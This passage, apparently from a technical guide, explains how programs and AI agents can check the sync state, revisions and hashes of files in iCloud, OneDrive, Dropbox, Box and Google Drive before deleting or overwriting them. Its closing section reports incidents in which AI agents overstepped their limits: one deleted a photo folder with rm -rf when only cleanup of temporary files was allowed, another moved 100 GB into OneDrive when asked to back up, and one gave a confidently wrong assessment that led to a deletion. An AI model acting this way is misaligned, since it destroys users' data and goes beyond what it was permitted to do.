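These values are reliable only if the sync software tracks its own work correctly, and it doesn't always. Borrill describes files that stay in the "Uploading" state indefinitely during large syncs, and server failures that are never reported to applications. In *-startDownloadingUbiquitousItemAtURL:error*, a developer found that the "download requested" key was always false, even when the file later downloaded. One file never arrived, and macOS reported no error. It is better to wait for the result itself, such as a status of "Current" or an upload value of true, and to time out if it doesn't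 appear.

### Who can make these checks

Any program that can access the file can use the iCloud keys. icanhasjonas built icloud-tools on them and reports that they work from unsigned programs with no entitlements, the special permissions that Apple grants to particular apps. The user's privacy settings still apply. AppleInsider's *macOS Private Folders tells you how much you risk* (2026) reports that macOS 27.3 further restricts what AI tools can access, so an agent may get a permission error, which doesn't show whether the file is synced.

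File Provider has a more general test, the function `getIdentifierForUserVisibleFile`. It takes the path that a user sees and returns the item's identifier and domain, which together show that a File Provider client manages the file and which account it belongs to. This would be the nearest Mac equivalent of the Windows folder-level test if any program could use it, but Apple's *NSFileProviderManager* describes its class as a way for an app to communicate with its own File Provider extension. Dropbox's app can use the function to look up a Dropbox file. An agent has no extension of its own, so if its lookup fails, the file may still be managed.

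For services other than iCloud, an agent can therefore use only the file's location, the client's own settings and commands, and Apple's diagnostic tools. The tool for File Provider is `fileproviderctl`. Apple's manual page, *fileproviderctl*, lists a `dump` command that prints the state of the file provider system and all its providers. In *Error when materializing files*, a developer used the dump to trace why users couldn't open dataless files, and found an "invalid argument" error from the time of the failure. But the output is long, and Apple doesn't offer it as a stable format for other programs to read.

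Much of what older guides recommend no longer works:

| Command | What it did | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| `brctl download` | Downloaded an iCloud file | Apple removed it in Sonoma |
| `brctl evict` | Removed an iCloud file's content from the disk | Apple removed it in Sonoma |
| `fileproviderctl materialize` | Downloaded a File Provider file | Apple removed it in macOS 14.4 |
| `fileproviderctl evict`, `listproviders`, `domain` | Removed content, listed clients, managed domains | Reported missing in macOS 14.4 |

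The first three rows come from icanhasjonas, who wrote icloud-tools because Apple supplied no replacement. The last row is weaker evidence because it comes from DroidWin's *fileproviderctl command is not working in Sonoma*, a troubleshooting page that also describes the tool crashing in the Terminal. The manual page still lists `materialize`. macOS is now at version 27, so a script should run `fileproviderctl --help` and use only what the installed version supports.

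### Pinned files

macOS Sequoia (2024) added "Keep Downloaded" to the Finder's menu for iCloud Drive. It pins a file or folder, so macOS won't evict it. The Eclectic Light Company's *Sequoia introduces pinning to iCloud Drive* (2024) notes that pinning works only with Optimise Mac Storage on, which makes sense because iCloud evicts nothing when that setting is off.

macOS records the pin in an extended attribute, a named piece of data attached to a file or folder. Its full name is com.apple.fileprovider.pinned#PX. When the user pins report.docx itself, the file gets the attribute. When the user pins the folder Clients, only Clients gets it, and everything inside stays unmarked. Howard Oakley, quoted in *Pinning iCloud Drive in Sequoia* (2024), could find no single test for whether a file is pinned. A program has to check the file and then each folder above it:

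```
p="$HOME/Documents/Clients/report.docx"
while [ "$p" != "$HOME" ]; do
  xattr "$p" | grep -q fileprovider.pinned && echo "pinned at $p"
  p=$(dirname "$p")
done
```

The letters after the # control what macOS does with an attribute when it copies or syncs the file. Attributes marked S can sync through iCloud Drive, but the pin has only P and X, as *Extended Attributes Flags in Tahoe* shows. A pin should therefore apply only to the Mac where it was set. If the owner has pinned report.docx on a desktop Mac, their laptop may still evict it.

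### Removing a download without deleting the file

The Finder's "Remove Download" command evicts an iCloud file, and programs can do the same by calling `evictUbiquitousItem`. Ziqiao Chen of Apple's developer relations team explains in *handling files offloaded to iCloud?* that eviction, unlike deletion, leaves the file's metadata on the Mac, and that macOS downloads the content again when someone opens the file.

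Chen was answering a developer whose app seemed to treat eviction as deletion. The app kept its documents in ~/Documents and ran a clean-up whenever a user deleted one. The clean-up had also run for some documents that users had never deleted. Those users' disks had filled up, macOS had moved the documents' content to iCloud, and the folder watcher had reported the files as removed. The thread doesn't establish the exact cause, but with the old stubs, eviction removed the ordinary filename from the folder, which a watcher could easily report as a deletion.

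A program that reacts to deletions should recheck the path before it does anything permanent. If report.docx is still there with the SF_DATALESS flag set, or an .icloud stub has replaced it, the user hasn't deleted it.

Before evicting a file, an agent should check that the upload value is true and that the file has no unresolved conflict. The `icloud evict` command in icloud-tools skips pinned files, and its `--dry-run` option lists the files without changing them.

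A Mac's saved earlier versions of a document should survive eviction, because macOS stores them separately. They don't sync to iCloud Drive, which holds only the latest version. In an example from The Eclectic Light Company, Mac A saves a document three times. Mac B receives it, saves two more versions and shuts down, and then Mac A saves it again. Mac A now has four versions but not the first of Mac B's edits, which exists only on Mac B. So if an agent ruins report.docx and the damage syncs, the last good version may be on a different Mac from the one the agent is using, or may no longer exist.

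### OneDrive's commands on the Mac

On the Mac, OneDrive's own program can read and change pin states. It uses the same three states as on Windows, and Microsoft gives a command for each. The program's full path is /Applications/OneDrive.App/Contents/MacOS/OneDrive, shortened here to OneDrive:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `OneDrive /getpin <path>` | Shows the current state and changes nothing |
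| `OneDrive /pin <path>` | Always available: OneDrive downloads the file and keeps it on the Mac |
| `OneDrive /clearpin <path>` | Locally available: the file is no longer pinned |
| `OneDrive /unpin <path>` | Online-only: OneDrive removes the content from the Mac and keeps the cloud file |

Microsoft says to quit the OneDrive app before changing a file's state. A script that does this should restart the app afterwards, or the user's files will stop syncing without any obvious sign. Adding `/r` applies the change to everything in a folder. Running `/pin` and then `/clearpin` makes an online-only file locally available, as on Windows.

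### Dataless files in snapshots

Mac backup programs often copy files from a snapshot, a read-only record of a disk at one moment. In 2026 a backup developer asked on Apple's forum why dataless files kept producing timeout errors. The developer could reproduce the errors in one case, with 19 WhatsApp files totalling 189 MB. Trying to read one of these files from a snapshot produced the error within one or two milliseconds, too quickly for a network request to have timed out.

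Kevin Elliott, an Apple support engineer, replied in *Backing up dataless files* that the download couldn't be saved because a snapshot can't accept new data. A snapshot also appears at a different path from the original disk, so the cloud client wouldn't recognise the folder as one it manages. He expected similar failures on any read-only disk, on a Mac's disk attached to another computer, and wherever the client had stopped working or was missing. Files accessed through a network share might fail too.

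Elliott advised against materialising dataless files found in a snapshot. A backup program should copy the dataless entry as it is if it can, or leave it out. If users want the cloud content backed up, the program should do that as a separate job, because files downloaded over several hours don't show the disk at a single moment. They may also need more space than the Mac has. Elliott thought SF_DATALESS worked well for spotting and skipping these files. He recommended downloading them with Apple's file coordination functions, which handle long network delays better than an ordinary read.

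Any agent that restores or compares files can encounter a backup copy of report.docx that has the right name and size but no content. Copying it over a damaged original would not restore the text.

### Folders that remain after the client has gone

A folder in ~/Library/CloudStorage is good evidence of a sync client but not proof. AdrienMuller-4493 (2026) reported in *OneDrive for Mac*, a question posted on Microsoft's Q&A forum in May, that three OneDrive folders remained in CloudStorage after OneDrive and all the Office apps had been uninstalled. No Microsoft process was running. A location test would have classed all three folders as sync-managed.

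Commands run on the folders also gave contradictory results. `ls` printed "total 0", as it would for an empty folder, and then timed out, but `rm -rf` failed to delete the same folder because it was "not empty". Deleting File Provider's stored data didn't help, and neither did trying again from recovery mode. A Microsoft moderator, Kai-H, thought that macOS had kept a broken File Provider entry after the client was gone, and advised against more forced deletion. Running OneDrive's uninstaller a second time finally worked.

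An agent that read only the first line of the `ls` output would have reported an empty folder. Any listing that ends in an error is incomplete.

Apple's *NSFileProviderDomain* has separate values for a domain that is present but disconnected and for one that the user has turned off. AdrienMuller-4493's folders had no client left to restart, but a domain in either of these states could start syncing again, so an agent should treat its files as managed.

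Leftover folders can also hold real files. St.Clair reports in *delete one onedrive folder from cloudstorage?* that two OneDrive folders remained after the app was removed, with subtly different versions of the same 26 GB of files. Matt (2025), in *OneDrive macOS signed into 2 versions*, describes a school's Macs with two folders named for the school, one of which had "(2)" on the end. Everything was syncing to the "(2)" folder. Someone tidying up would probably have kept the folder without the suffix and deleted the synced one, along with its files in the cloud.

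## What the cloud service's own record shows: revision IDs, hashes and times

The in-sync state on Windows and the "current" status on a Mac can both be out of date, because they depend on what the sync client last received from the cloud. To find out what the cloud holds now, a program has to query the service. OneDrive, Google Drive, Dropbox and Box each have a web API, a set of requests that programs can send over the internet. The reply for report.docx includes an identifier for its current version, the times of its last changes and usually a hash of its content.

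These requests need an access token, which the user grants by signing in, but deleting a synced file on the laptop doesn't. An agent may therefore be able to delete a file from the cloud through the sync client without being able to look it up there first.

### From a local path to the cloud item

The simplest method is to take the sync root off the front of the local path. If the root is C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive, then C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive\Clients\report.docx becomes Clients/report.docx. Microsoft Graph, the web API for OneDrive, accepts that path below the drive's top folder:

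```
GET https://graph.microsoft.com/v1.0/me/drive/root:/Clients/report.docx
```

Dropbox also accepts a path, in this case /Clients/report.docx. With Google Drive, a program has to find the folder and search it for report.docx. It also has to handle more than one result, because a name isn't necessarily unique within a folder, according to Google's reference page for files, *REST Resource*.

Microsoft Office has to solve the same problem when someone double-clicks a synced document, because it needs the cloud version for co-authoring (several people editing at once). Microsoft describes how Office does this on Windows with other companies' sync clients:

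1. Office reads the list of sync roots under HKEY_CURRENT_USER\SOFTWARE\SyncEngines\Providers in the registry, the Windows settings database. Each root's folder is in a value called MountPoint.
2. If the document is inside one of these folders, Office requests its properties from the client that registered the folder.
3. The client returns the document's cloud address and the hash it had when it last matched the cloud.
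4. Office hashes the file on the disk and compares the two hashes.

If the hashes differ, the file has a local change that hasn't synced. Office then opens only the local file, because working on the cloud version would create a conflict.

OneDrive lists its folders in the same part of the registry, with one entry called "Personal" and one for each business folder. PowerShell can print them:

```
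Get-ChildItem HKCU:\SOFTWARE\SyncEngines\Providers -Recurse |
  Get-ItemProperty | Select-Object PSChildName, MountPoint
```

A program should compare whole folder names when it looks for the matching root. Work accounts usually sync to a folder with a name like "OneDrive - Contoso", so a program that only checks whether a path begins with C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive would also match files in C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive - Contoso and look them up in the wrong account.

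According to Microsoft's *Scenarios and edge cases*, Office opens the document as a local file if the sync client has stopped, times out or leaves out a required property. That is reasonable for a word processor, since the client can upload the saved file later, but an agent about to delete the document can't treat a missing answer as proof that no client manages it. The client is also expected to reply "NotFound" if the owner drags a large document into the folder and opens it before the upload finishes, when the only copy is still on the laptop.

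On a Mac, Office first checks the key that programs use to find out whether a file is in iCloud. Microsoft reports that the key now also returns true for files that other companies' File Provider clients sync, although Apple's documentation implies that it covers only iCloud. An agent can therefore use the key to test whether a file is sync-managed, but it still has to check the file's location to distinguish iCloud Drive from, say, Dropbox.

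### Keeping the item's identifier

Looking up a file by path in the cloud service returns whichever file has that name now. Suppose a colleague renames report.docx to report-2025.docx on the website and then creates a new report.docx. Until the laptop syncs, its report.docx is still the old document, but a lookup by path returns the new one. The two hashes differ, and the program could wrongly conclude that someone has rewritten the old document.

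All four services also give each file an ID. According to Microsoft, the ID in the cloud addresses that Office receives from sync clients stays the same when someone moves or renames the file. A program that expects to return to a file should therefore save the ID when it first finds the file. If the path and the ID later lead to different files, the program should stop and work out which one the local file corresponds to.

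Microsoft warns that an item's ID may change when someone moves the item into a folder that belongs to another drive, such as one a colleague has shared.

### Wrong accounts and shared folders

In the Graph request above, "me" means whoever granted the access token. Suppose Ana has a personal and a work account, and the agent has a token only for the personal one. If the agent looks up a document from the work folder, Graph may return "not found", which makes it seem that the laptop has the only copy. The personal account may also have its own Clients/report.docx, in which case the agent would compare two unrelated documents.

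Microsoft Graph's replies identify the drive that holds an item. Microsoft's *itemReference resource type* lists a driveId for the drive and a driveType of "personal", "business" or "documentLibrary". The last is a library in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for files that belong to an organisation or team. A program should check these values against the account that owns the sync root before it compares any content.

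Shared files have two records. In an example from Microsoft's *drive*, a file called March Proposal.docx has the ID 1312abc in the list of items shared with the user. The same entry contains a remoteItem with the ID 1991210caf!192 and the owner's driveId, 1991210caf. The original is in the owner's drive, so the program should request that one:

```
GET https://graph.microsoft.com/v1.0/drives/1991210caf/items/1991210caf!192
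```

### What each service records

| Service | Version identifiers | Content hashes | Modification time from the service | Modification time a client can supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneDrive and SharePoint | eTag, cTag | quickXorHash | lastModifiedDateTime | fileSystemInfo |
| Google Drive | headRevisionId, version | md5Checksum, sha1Checksum, sha256Checksum | None listed | modifiedTime |
| Dropbox | rev | content_hash | server_modified | client_modified |
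| Box | etag | sha1 | modified_at | content_modified_at |

OneDrive has two version identifiers because a file can change without its content changing. According to Microsoft, the eTag covers both content and metadata, while the cTag stays the same if only the metadata changes. Renaming report.docx, for example, changes its eTag but not its cTag.

In Google Drive, a file's headRevisionId identifies its current revision. The version number goes up with every change on the server, including changes the user can't see, so a higher number doesn't mean that anyone edited the text. Google Docs documents have no headRevisionId or checksums, so the version number is the best sign of a change.

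For OneDrive, Microsoft guarantees only quickXorHash across both home and work accounts. The algorithm is Microsoft's own, so a program needs Microsoft's published code to calculate the hash of a local file. Microsoft also documents a SHA-256 field but tells developers not to use it. Personal accounts used to supply SHA-1, a common standard hash, until Microsoft (2023) announced that it would stop guaranteeing the field that July. In the forum thread *Microsoft is switching Onedrive personal to quickXorHash from SHA1*, an rclone developer said the change would affect, among other things, comparisons with services that use SHA-1, such as Box, and any SHA-1 values that people had stored. An older script that still requests SHA-1 may get nothing back, and it should treat the missing hash as unknown, not as a mismatch.

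### Which times to trust

The times in the table's last column are only as reliable as the device or program that sent them. According to Dropbox's *FileMetadata*, the server stores the modification time sent by the desktop client, without verifying it. Dropbox advises developers to use client_modified only for display and not to decide whether a file has changed. On Google Drive, a program can set modifiedTime to any date.

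On Dropbox's forum, Tereza noticed that restoring an old version of a file changed server_modified but not client_modified. If the owner restores last month's version of report.docx today, the newest revision in the cloud has a client time from last month. A program that compared this with the modification time on the laptop would probably treat the cloud copy as out of date.

The service's timestamp records when a version arrived, not when someone wrote it, and doesn't depend on the laptop's clock. An edit made offline on Monday and uploaded on Friday gets Friday's time. Box records both times. In *About File Version sha1 hash*, jcleblanc explains that content_modified_at can be earlier than the upload, while modified_at doesn't reflect anything that happened before then.

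### iCloud Drive

iCloud Drive is missing from the table because Apple doesn't appear to offer other companies' programs a web API for a user's iCloud Drive files. CloudKit, Apple's cloud database for developers, gives an app access to its own data and not to report.docx in someone's Documents folder. An agent therefore can't request a revision ID or a server hash for the file.

The iCloud checks on a Mac all rely on the local sync software. To see what iCloud itself holds, someone can sign in to iCloud.com and download the file to compare it with the local copy.

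### Calculating Dropbox's content_hash

With a content hash, a program can compare a cloud file with a local one without downloading the cloud file. But hashing reads the whole local file, so the program should first check that the file isn't online-only. Reading an online-only file would download it, and the program would then be comparing the cloud copy with itself.

Dropbox's hash is not an ordinary SHA-256 of the file. According to Dropbox's *Content Hash*, a program splits the file into blocks of 4 MiB (4,194,304 bytes), hashes each block with SHA-256, joins the results and hashes them again. For a 10 MiB file, which is 10,485,760 bytes, the steps are:

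| Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hash block 1 | First 4,194,304 bytes | H1, 32 bytes |
| Hash block 2 | Next 4,194,304 bytes | H2, 32 bytes |
| Hash block 3 | Last 2,097,152 bytes | H3, 32 bytes |
| Join | H1, H2 and H3 in that order | 96 bytes |
| Hash the joined value | Those 96 bytes | content_hash, 64 hexadecimal characters |

In Python:

```
import hashlib

def content_hash(path):
    joined = b""
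    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        while block := f.read(4 * 1024 * 1024):
            joined += hashlib.sha256(block).digest()
    return hashlib.sha256(joined).hexdigest()
```

A common mistake is to join the block hashes as hexadecimal text instead of raw bytes. Each hash is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, so for a file with three blocks the last step would hash 192 characters instead of 96 bytes and give a different result. Even a 20 KB document, which has only one block, has a content_hash that doesn't match the output of a normal SHA-256 tool, because it is the hash of that block's hash. Dropbox publishes a test case, a 9,711,423-byte NASA picture of the Milky Way, with the hash of each of its three blocks and the final value.

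### Deciding between two versions

Suppose a program found on Monday that the laptop and cloud copies of report.docx had the same hash, A, and saved that hash with the cloud's revision ID, r7. On Tuesday it compares them again:

| Local hash | Cloud hash | Cloud revision | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | r7 | The copies are identical |
| B | A | r7 | The local copy is newer |
| A | B | r8 | The cloud copy is newer |
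| B | C | r8 | Both have changed, so there is a conflict |

The saved hash matters as much as the revision ID. In the last two rows, the revision has changed from r7 to r8, and only comparing the hash of the laptop's copy with A shows whether that copy has also changed.

A new revision ID doesn't always mean new content. If both hashes are still A but the revision is r8, someone may have renamed the file, or edited it and then restored the old text. If both hashes are B, the client has probably synced an edit since Monday. In both cases the copies match, and the program can save the new revision ID and hash.

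The program must save a revision ID only when the cloud's hash matches the local file's. Suppose it looks up the file on Tuesday morning, when the cloud has r8 but the laptop hasn't downloaded it yet, and replaces the saved r7 with r8 even though the hashes differ. In the afternoon the hashes still differ and the revision is still r8, so the cloud copy appears unchanged. The program then treats the laptop's copy as newer and may upload Monday's text over a colleague's work.

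### Without the last seen revision

An agent that starts work on a laptop for the first time has no notes from Monday. It finds hash B on the laptop and hash C in the cloud, at revision r8:

| If the last synced hash was | Then |
|---|---|
| B | The cloud copy is newer |
| C | The local copy is newer |
| Something else | Both have changed |

The two hashes don't show which row is correct, and the agent can't learn anything from r8 without an earlier ID to compare it with. The case can't be decided from these facts alone. The same is true of the two prices in report.docx when there is no record of the original price.

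On Windows, the agent may be able to get the last synced hash from the sync client, since some clients supply it when it's requested the way Office does. The service may also keep earlier versions. If one of them has the same hash as the laptop's file, hash B, the laptop most likely has an old copy that the client hasn't updated. But the owner may have just restored that version from a backup on purpose, so the agent should ask before replacing it. If no old version matches, the laptop probably has work that the cloud has never received. The agent still won't know whether the cloud has changed as well, so it should keep both copies.

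### When the newest work is in neither copy

Matching hashes don't always mean that the laptop and the cloud have the latest text. According to Microsoft, when Office opens a synced document with co-authoring, it sends the owner's edits straight to the cloud service and doesn't write them to the file on disk. The sync client is expected to update that file separately, so the local copy can be behind the cloud even when the owner typed the changes on the same laptop.

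If the laptop is offline, Office keeps the edits only in its own cache. According to Microsoft, Word's title bar then shows "Pending Upload", and the edits stay in the cache even after the owner closes the document. An agent that compares the local file, the cloud file and its saved record at this point finds that all three match, even though none of them contains the edits.

If the agent then edits the file on the disk, the owner may not see the result. The next time the owner opens report.docx, Office displays the cached version instead of the one in the folder. Microsoft documents this for other companies' sync clients that support co-authoring. Before working on an Office document, an agent should ask the owner to close it and let any pending upload finish.

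In another of Microsoft's cases, the file on disk matches the client's last synced hash, but the service has newer changes. Office opens the local file immediately, then requests those changes from the service and displays them. The file in the folder stays out of date until the client syncs the changes.

### False mismatches

Two copies can have different hashes even if nobody has edited either. The best-known cause is SharePoint, which can write a library's properties into Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. This changes the file's bytes and often its size, but not the text. Microsoft's *OneDrive sizes and dates don't match* says that OneDrive does not "compress, change or modify your files" on upload. That may not rule out such changes for work accounts, because OneDrive for work and school runs on SharePoint.

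A .docx file is a ZIP archive with the main text in one part and the properties in others. If a program has both versions, it can compare the text directly:

```
import zipfile

def main_text(path):
    with zipfile.ZipFile(path) as z:
        return z.read("word/document.xml")

print(main_text("local.docx") == main_text("cloud.docx"))
```

If the result is True, the main text and its formatting codes are the same. Comments, headers and pictures are in other parts of the archive, so the program should check those too before it discards a copy. After uploading an Office file to SharePoint, the program should save the hash that the service reports, not the one it calculated before the upload. Otherwise, the next time it checks, it will detect a change that nobody made.

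Other mismatches come from the comparison itself. OneDrive returns quickXorHash as base64 text, while Dropbox returns its hash as hexadecimal text. PowerShell's Get-FileHash prints uppercase letters where most APIs use lowercase, so a case-sensitive comparison can fail even when the hashes are the same. A program might also hash a file while Word is still saving it. Hashing the file again a few seconds later usually reveals this.

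### Conditional writes

A check can be out of date by the time an agent acts on it. Suppose an agent finds report.docx at revision r7 and spends two minutes preparing a new version. If a colleague saves r8 in the meantime, an ordinary upload will replace r8 without the agent having seen it.

In a conditional write, the agent specifies the version it expects to replace. The service compares this with the current version and rejects the upload if they differ. Because the service makes the comparison while handling the request, the agent doesn't have to rely on an earlier check.

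OneDrive and Box use the If-Match header, a standard part of web requests. On Box, this request deletes file 12345 only if its etag is still 1:

```
DELETE /2.0/files/12345 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.box.com
Authorization: Bearer <the user's token>
If-Match: 1
```

If the etag has changed, Box returns error 412, "Precondition Failed", and doesn't change the file. Box's *Ensure consistency with headers* lists uploads, deletions and changes to a file's information among the requests that support the header. Moves are an exception, because Box always moves the latest version, even if the program last read an older one.

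On OneDrive, a program can put either the eTag or the cTag in If-Match. The cTag suits an upload of new text, since a colleague's rename won't block the upload. The stricter eTag suits a deletion, since a new name may mean someone still wants the file. According to Microsoft, an upload with the common PUT request replaces an existing file by default if the header is missing.

Large uploads to OneDrive take several requests. Microsoft describes the If-Match check on the request that starts the upload, but doesn't say whether OneDrive repeats it when the last part arrives. If a colleague saves a new version while a large video is still uploading, the change might therefore go undetected. On personal accounts, the program can delay the final step and send If-Match again with the request that completes the upload.

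Dropbox has its own version of the same idea, with three modes for an upload. "Add" doesn't overwrite an existing file that differs, "overwrite" always does, and "update" does so only if the program supplies the current rev. In Python:

```
dbx.files_upload(data, "/Clients/report.docx",
    mode=dropbox.files.WriteMode.update(last_seen_rev),
    autorename=False, strict_conflict=True)
```

The last two settings are worth including. With autorename on, Dropbox can save the upload under another name instead of refusing it, which leaves a conflict copy. In the normal update mode, Dropbox always writes the file if nothing is at that path, so the agent would restore a document that a colleague had deliberately deleted in the meantime. Dropbox says strict_conflict makes this an error.

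Google's list of file fields doesn't include an ETag, the value that If-Match normally needs. A program can compare headRevisionId just before it uploads, which shortens the time in which it could miss another change but doesn't eliminate it.

When a service refuses a change, the agent should download the new version and redo its work on that. Repeating the same upload with the new revision ID would overwrite the colleague's edit.

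### Why a local delete has no such guard

The command `rm report.docx` does not accept a revision ID, so the operating system removes whatever is at that path and reports success. The sync client detects the deletion later.

Suppose the agent reads r7 on the laptop and decides that the document is no longer needed. Just before the agent runs the delete command, the client downloads r8, in which a colleague has added ten pages. The command then deletes r8 from the laptop. Because the client's record also lists r8 as the last synced version, the client treats this as an ordinary deletion of an up-to-date file and deletes the cloud copy too. If the client hadn't yet downloaded r8, it might have detected a conflict and kept the colleague's version. Even then, the agent would have received no error, because its command had already finished.

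An agent with access to the web API can delete the cloud item instead and let the client remove the laptop's copy. OneDrive supports If-Match for this request and moves the file to the recycle bin. The request can also include an option to ignore locks held by other people's editing sessions, which an agent should leave out. Dropbox has a parent_rev setting that deletes a file only if its rev still matches. Google Drive's delete request skips the trash, so setting the file's "trashed" field is safer.

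These guards work less well on folders. Dropbox's parent_rev doesn't support folders. A OneDrive folder has an eTag, but Microsoft says it changes only when the folder's own properties change. If a colleague rewrites every document in the Clients folder, the folder's eTag stays the same and a conditional delete of the folder would still succeed. To protect the documents, the agent has to delete them one at a time, each with its own eTag, and then remove the empty folder.

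A conditional delete in the cloud also doesn't check for edits that exist only on the laptop. If report.docx has unsynced changes, its cloud eTag still matches the one the agent has, so the service accepts the deletion. The client should then treat the edited local file as a conflict and keep it, but the agent can avoid relying on that by comparing the local and cloud hashes before deleting.

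## AI agents working in synced folders, 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its Claude Cowork agent for the Mac in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Cowork and similar agents were soon working in synced folders. Most reports of the resulting damage come from users describing their own mishaps, so they can't establish how often it happens, but they do show which checks would have helped.

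### The deleted family photos

Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and allowed it to delete temporary Office files. Cowork deleted a folder holding about 15 years of her photos. This account comes from Davidov's own posts, quoted in NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, and a screenshot of Claude's explanation. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* reports that Claude wrote in the screenshot that its script had run `rm -rf` on "what it thought was a separate empty folder". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* describes the deletion as alleged.

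NDTV reports that Davidov lost over 15,000 photos, while the post it quotes describes "tens of thousands of files" loading during the recovery. Both figures could be right, since the recovery may have brought back other files too. Landymore gives no number.

The command `rm -rf` deletes a folder and its contents without confirmation and bypasses the Trash. The photos were also gone from iCloud, and neither Time Machine nor disk recovery tools brought them back. Apple support then directed Davidov to an iCloud feature that restores files deleted in the last 30 days.

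That recovery is good evidence that iCloud managed the folder, so Apple's key for items in iCloud would probably have returned true on the Mac. Neither news report mentions Cowork checking it. But the check might not have saved the photos, because the script's mistake was about what the folder contained. The command `rmdir` would have prevented the loss, because it removes only empty folders and would have stopped with an error.

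Davidov wrote that Cowork had been trying to rename something. Capitalization may explain what went wrong, though the reports don't confirm this. Cowork ran commands in a Linux virtual machine, and Linux treats "Photos" and "photos" as different names, while Macs normally treat them as the same. A script that assumed Linux naming rules could have deleted "photos" as a spare folder when it was the original.

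Syncing carried the deletion to iCloud, but it also made the recovery possible, because iCloud kept a copy for 30 days.

### The wrong OneDrive container

A Mac user described deleting 93 GB of OneDrive data based on a table Claude had produced. After a reinstallation, the Mac had two copies of the client, OneDrive and OneDrive(2), and two data folders, of 52 GB and 93 GB, in ~/Library/Group Containers, where related Mac apps keep shared data. The user asked Claude which folder was still in use.

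Claude compared the modification dates and sizes of the folders in CloudStorage, then labelled the 52 GB folder active and the 93 GB folder stale. The user deleted the 93 GB folder with `rm -rf`. OneDrive then prompted the user to sign in again, because the deleted folder was the active one.

The deleted folder was the client's private storage, not a sync root, so the client would not have copied the deletion to the cloud. The user's files survived because they had already synced. An edit that had not yet uploaded might have been lost.

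Claude had evidence against its table before the user acted on it. The user had told Claude which installation was signed out, and the table contradicted this. The user also wrote afterwards that listing the folders inside the container and comparing them with the active OneDrive would have taken 30 seconds. A more direct check is to ask macOS which container the running client has open:

```
lsof -c OneDrive | grep "Group Containers"
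```

If the command prints a path in one container, that container is in use. No output proves nothing, since OneDrive may not be running.

Modification dates were weak evidence here because a reinstallation can write to an old container, and an active client with nothing to sync may not modify its own container for a while. This problem is separate from the clock errors that mislead sync clients.

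A confirmation prompt wouldn't have helped, because the user read the table, believed it and typed the delete command personally.

### A backup that became a move

In May 2026 a Windows user reported on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, that the agent had moved everything on the D: drive, more than 100 GB, into OneDrive and left only cloud placeholders on the PC. According to *Critical Data Mismanagement and Accidental 100GB Migration by AI Agent*, the user had asked the agent to "Create a backup of the ERP project to OneDrive every 15 minutes." The project was business software in one folder on that drive.

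This is one side's account. A Cursor staff member asked for the exact commands, the request ID and the model's name, but the thread doesn't establish what ran.

The user had named OneDrive as the destination, so the agent didn't need to detect syncing, but it apparently failed to check the source. Windows' copying program, robocopy, has an `/L` option that lists what a command would do without doing it. A list that began at D:\ and ran to 100 GB would have shown the mistake before any file moved.

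The agent also needed to distinguish copying from moving. The user wanted a second copy, but moving the original into a sync root leaves OneDrive with the only copy, and OneDrive may then remove the content from the PC.

The staff member thought the data was almost certainly recoverable if the agent had moved it rather than deleted it. The suggested remedies were to turn off Files On-Demand or choose "Always keep on this device", and to copy the files back to D: once they had downloaded. Both options require room for all 100 GB on the drive that holds the OneDrive folder. Before copying each file, a program could check the file's RECALL_ON_DATA_ACCESS attribute to confirm that its content had downloaded.

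To prevent a repeat, the staff member recommended turning off automatic commands or blocking a list of them, including `Move-Item`, `Remove-Item` and `robocopy /MIR`. The list would apply in any folder, synced or not, but wouldn't stop a script that moved the files another way.

### Unwanted downloads and vanishing folders

An agent can cause problems in a synced folder without deleting anything. In *Codex + VS Code + OneDrive*, a user describes installing Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to work on a Python project stored in a business OneDrive. The user had recently made many files online-only to save space. Soon after Codex installed its Windows sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands), OneDrive began downloading hotel, Uber and coffee receipts from outside the project.

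The user checked OneDrive's activity, Task Manager and Codex's settings but couldn't find out what was reading the files. The timing suggests it was Codex, though another program could have started the downloads. The user uninstalled Codex anyway because they were no longer confident they knew what it could access.

Windows made the missing information available. A program that scans folders can check each file for the RECALL_ON_DATA_ACCESS attribute and skip any that would need downloading. The user proposed something simpler, a warning when someone opens a project inside OneDrive with Files On-Demand turned on.

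*Cloud sync is the wrong storage layer for AI agents* is another first-person account. An agent created a folder, wrote a blog post in it and reported success, but 30 seconds later both were gone. This happened three times in one session before the agent chose a path elsewhere. According to the author, OneDrive found no such folder on the server and deleted the local one to match.

A working sync client would upload a folder the agent had just created. OneDrive may have lost its record of the last sync or had some other fault, but the account of the incident doesn't include logs that would show the cause.

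A successful write shows only that the local disk accepted the data. If the agent has access to OneDrive's web API, it can check there for the new folder and keep its own copy outside the sync root until the folder appears.

People setting up an agent get contradictory advice about where to put its files. *Complete Beginner Guide* (2026), which covers Cowork, recommends a workspace in iCloud Drive or OneDrive. The vanishing-folders account recommends moving agents' files out of synced folders and sharing them with Git, a version-control system. Borrill also recommends keeping Git repositories outside iCloud. An agent that writes many files in quick succession can avoid the sync client by working in an unsynced folder, but the user then has to arrange backups and copy finished work into the synced folder.

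### Borrill's audit of 72 files

In February 2026 Borrill wanted to clear out an iCloud Drive folder containing 72 files, but only if each had an identical copy elsewhere in iCloud Drive. The check ran in a Claude Code session (Anthropic's coding agent) inside a Linux virtual machine, which had access to his iCloud Drive. It calculated a SHA-256 hash for all 72 files in about 45 seconds without an error. The second stage, hashing the supposed copies in four other locations, went badly:

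| Result | Number of files | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 10 | All ten copies dated from the same session |
| Differed | 3 | One file in the folder due for deletion was newer than its counterpart |
| Could not be checked | 59 | The copies were missing or the session had no permission to read them |

The folder that Borrill was considering deleting held version 0.85 of a 50-page document, and the folder he regarded as its proper home held an older version. Deleting the first folder would have destroyed the only copy of the latest text, so he kept it.

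This is the audit's most useful result, and it doesn't depend on why the other 59 checks failed, because the session could read both versions and their hashes differed. Borrill had expected the authoritative copy to be in the folder set aside for it, and only a file-by-file comparison showed that it wasn't.

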